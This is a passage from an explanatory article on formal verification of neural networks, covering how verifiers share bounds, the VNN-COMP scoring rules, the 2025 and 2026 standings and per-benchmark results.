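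| Venus | phase decisions and the resulting bounds | cuts that link two phases | at a small share of the solver's nodes | yes |
| α,β-CROWN | splits, weighted by multipliers | a bound on the output | in every subproblem | yes |
| MN-BaB | splits and joint constraints, weighted by multipliers | a bound on the output, scores for the next split | in every subproblem | yes |
| NeuralSAT | fixed phases, tightened input ranges | settled phases, conflicts | after every decision | yes |

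In most rows, bounds or phases are passed in both directions. They are easy to exchange because each concerns a single neuron, so any method can use them however they were found. However, an interval can't express a relation between variables, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

A multiplier keeps the relation but helps only with the bound it was tuned for. Every later deduction can use Marabou's intervals, though they lose more information.

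How often a verifier makes the exchange depends mainly on how long the analysis takes. For example, Marabou runs DeepPoly at every search state but computes joint bounds only before the search.

The verifiers also differ in how long they can keep a result. Bounds found after a split are valid only within that branch, whereas conflict clauses and Venus's cuts hold throughout the search. α,β-CROWN uses both kinds of result. Its multipliers belong to one subproblem, but the cuts it derives from proved subproblems can help in others.

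### The rules of VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared queries every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries, and the entrants vote on them. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half the entrants vote for it, and into the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do.

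The organisers run all programs on rented servers that cost the same. Entrants can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a GPU. Every query has a time limit, and the limits for a benchmark should total no more than six hours.

A verifier gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for a timeout. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. The organisers divide a verifier's points on each benchmark by those of the best verifier, multiply by 100, and add up the results. A negative result counts as zero.

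This gives every benchmark the same weight, however many queries it has. In 2026, each of CERSYVE's 12 queries was worth up to 8.3 points in the final score, while each of the 1,080 queries about the sentence classifiers was worth about 0.09.

The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that answered SAT must have supplied a valid counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong. An UNSAT answer counts as correct unless someone refutes it.

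A verifier can therefore gain points by guessing. Even if every wrong guess is caught, guessing UNSAT raises the score on average when more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. SobolBox, for instance, samples the input region and then searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, SobolBox got the same full score as the best sound verifiers on two benchmarks. On a third, it lost more points for two wrong answers than it gained for 19 correct ones.

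### The standings in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew before the end. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track nine. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six with 245. These are the scores in the regular track:

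| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |
| Agate | – | 0 |
| *Highest possible score* | *1,600* | *2,400* |

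α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2021 and 2024, came first both times. In 2026 it also got the full 600 points in the extended track.

Marabou entered in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026, so these results don't show how its form of exchange compares with those of current verifiers. ACAS Xu allows an indirect comparison. Marabou gave 124 UNSAT answers on it using the implications of Davis and Wu, though not under competition conditions, and five verifiers gave 139 each in the 2026 competition.

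In 2025, α,β-CROWN missed the full score on only two benchmarks, and on both the organisers had given credit for contradictory answers. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, Kaulen and colleagues credit NNV with 190 UNSAT answers and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 queries must have counted as both SAT and UNSAT. On the 100 MetaRoom queries, PyRAT got credit for 97 UNSAT answers and α,β-CROWN for five counterexamples, so at least two must have counted as both.

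The contradictions appeared when the organisers required counterexamples to break the property exactly. The same counterexample can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so Kaulen and colleagues also calculated the scores with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With this tolerance, NNV had 19 wrong answers, PyRAT had two, and α,β-CROWN got the full 1,600 points. Some of NNV's answers may have come from a method its developers use for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

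The organisers changed the check in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly in the permitted region. If its output misses the forbidden set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another verifier's UNSAT answer wrong. That may be why, on 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 UNSAT answers and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, which together exceed the number of queries by one.

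### Results by benchmark

The next table shows how many queries four of the programs each solved in 2026 on 12 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It counts correct SAT and UNSAT answers together and ignores penalties. Parameters are the weights and biases of a network.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
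| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 963 | 823 |
| MalBeWare, malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 148 | 149 | 149 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 108 | 52 |
| CORA, small image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 152 | 151 | 147 |
| NN4Sys, computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 184 | 121 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 | 33 |
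| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 136 | 35 |
| Certified training | not stated | 60 | 38 | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 63 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16, large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that shows how many queries can be solved without case splits. It runs an attack to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN on the original query. Across the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but gave only 544 correct UNSAT answers, 27% as many. Attacks find most of the known counterexamples, but most proofs need more than network-level propagation on the original query.

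The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude queries that CROWN or a similar method could prove. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so that benchmark is no longer much of a test of branch and bound.

ReluSplitter tests the search more directly by rewriting a network to have more unstable neurons while still computing the same function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved every query, while SuperSimple solved fewer than half.

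On ACAS Xu, three verifiers solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Judging by their order and answers, the first 45 queries appear to test property φ₁ on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT solved each of these in less than three seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per query on φ₁ and left four queries unfinished. Some of this speedup comes from better hardware.

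Penalties kept NeuralSAT out of third place in 2026. It gave 963 correct answers about the sentence classifiers, but 86 penalties brought its total down to −3,270 points, so it scored zero on that benchmark. Without those penalties, it would have gained 89 points and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

Most of NeuralSAT's 86 penalties were probably for counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, not for false claims of UNSAT. Adding the 86 to NeuralSAT's 573 valid counterexamples gives 659, close to the 662 that α,β-CROWN found. NeuralSAT had no penalties on the sentence classifiers in 2025, and its team lists the same code version for both years. The stricter check may therefore explain the penalties, unless the team forgot to update the version number.

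The transformer benchmark shows the opposite problem, an answer that nobody could check. ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries and got the highest score, while α,β-CROWN settled only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed every query for which a standard attack finds one. ACT had ten penalties on other benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. Its transformer result therefore needs independent confirmation. The organisers of both editions name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal.

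### What a ranking can't separate

The top eight programs in 2026 all ran on machines with GPUs, although NNV uses the GPU for only one of its methods. Machines that cost the same may not suit every method equally, because backward substitution runs well on a GPU while simplex and most mixed-integer solvers run on the CPU. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026. Its result on NN4Sys rose from 40 to 163 of 194 queries, but the program had also changed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the hardware.

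Each entry also combines many techniques, and the competition score measures only their combined performance. α,β-CROWN tunes slopes and multipliers, adds several kinds of cuts, and uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample and tightens hidden-layer bounds. They report that it reduced total running time by more than half on one control problem.

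Vibecheck makes it even harder to attribute a verifier's rank to a new idea. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines familiar methods, including α-CROWN-style slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU, though Bak and Wehbe think their version of GPU branch and bound may be new. Vibecheck solved 3,108 of the regular queries, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties.

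Entrants can also influence the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. For CIFAR-100, it used CROWN to train the networks, which makes them better suited to that kind of relaxation. But the three benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN scored below 100 are all among those seven, so the team's influence on the benchmarks doesn't explain its first place.

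Year-on-year comparisons are difficult too. α,β-CROWN solved 129 CIFAR-100 queries in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but NeuralSAT's count also rose, from 112 to 137. If NeuralSAT's code was the same, the 2026 queries were probably easier. The queries certainly change on some benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 sentence-classifier queries in both years, but 433 were UNSAT in 2025 and 418 in 2026.

A lower-ranked verifier may solve queries that a higher-ranked one can't. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, yet each solved many queries that the other missed. In 2026, PyRAT solved 42 more NN4Sys queries than NeuralSAT, while NeuralSAT solved 26 more TinyImageNet queries than PyRAT. α,β-CROWN solved at least as many queries as either of them on every regular benchmark, so running them alongside it would help less than these differences suggest. It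 might still help a little, since α,β-CROWN missed at least one counterexample on TinyImageNet, where it found 38 and Vibecheck found 39.

### The queries that remain open

Certified training is the hardest benchmark in the 2026 regular track; the best entrant left 22 of its 60 queries unsolved. Its networks are image classifiers trained to be provably robust. To build the benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries, and 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. He then chose ten queries for each of six networks. Of each ten, α,β-CROWN had solved four in less than 100 seconds and three in between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three.

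On the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to 1 and −1, no verifier gave a correct UNSAT answer. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and left nine queries unsolved. If we leave out ACT's result, α,β-CROWN also did best on the transformers, where it left 77 of 200 queries unsolved. On CIFAR-100 it again solved the most queries and left 40 of 200 unsolved.

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed to solve 77 queries about transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Some of the VGG16 queries let only one pixel vary, which keeps most neurons stable. The transformer queries let every pixel vary and involve functions such as softmax, which can't be split into linear pieces.
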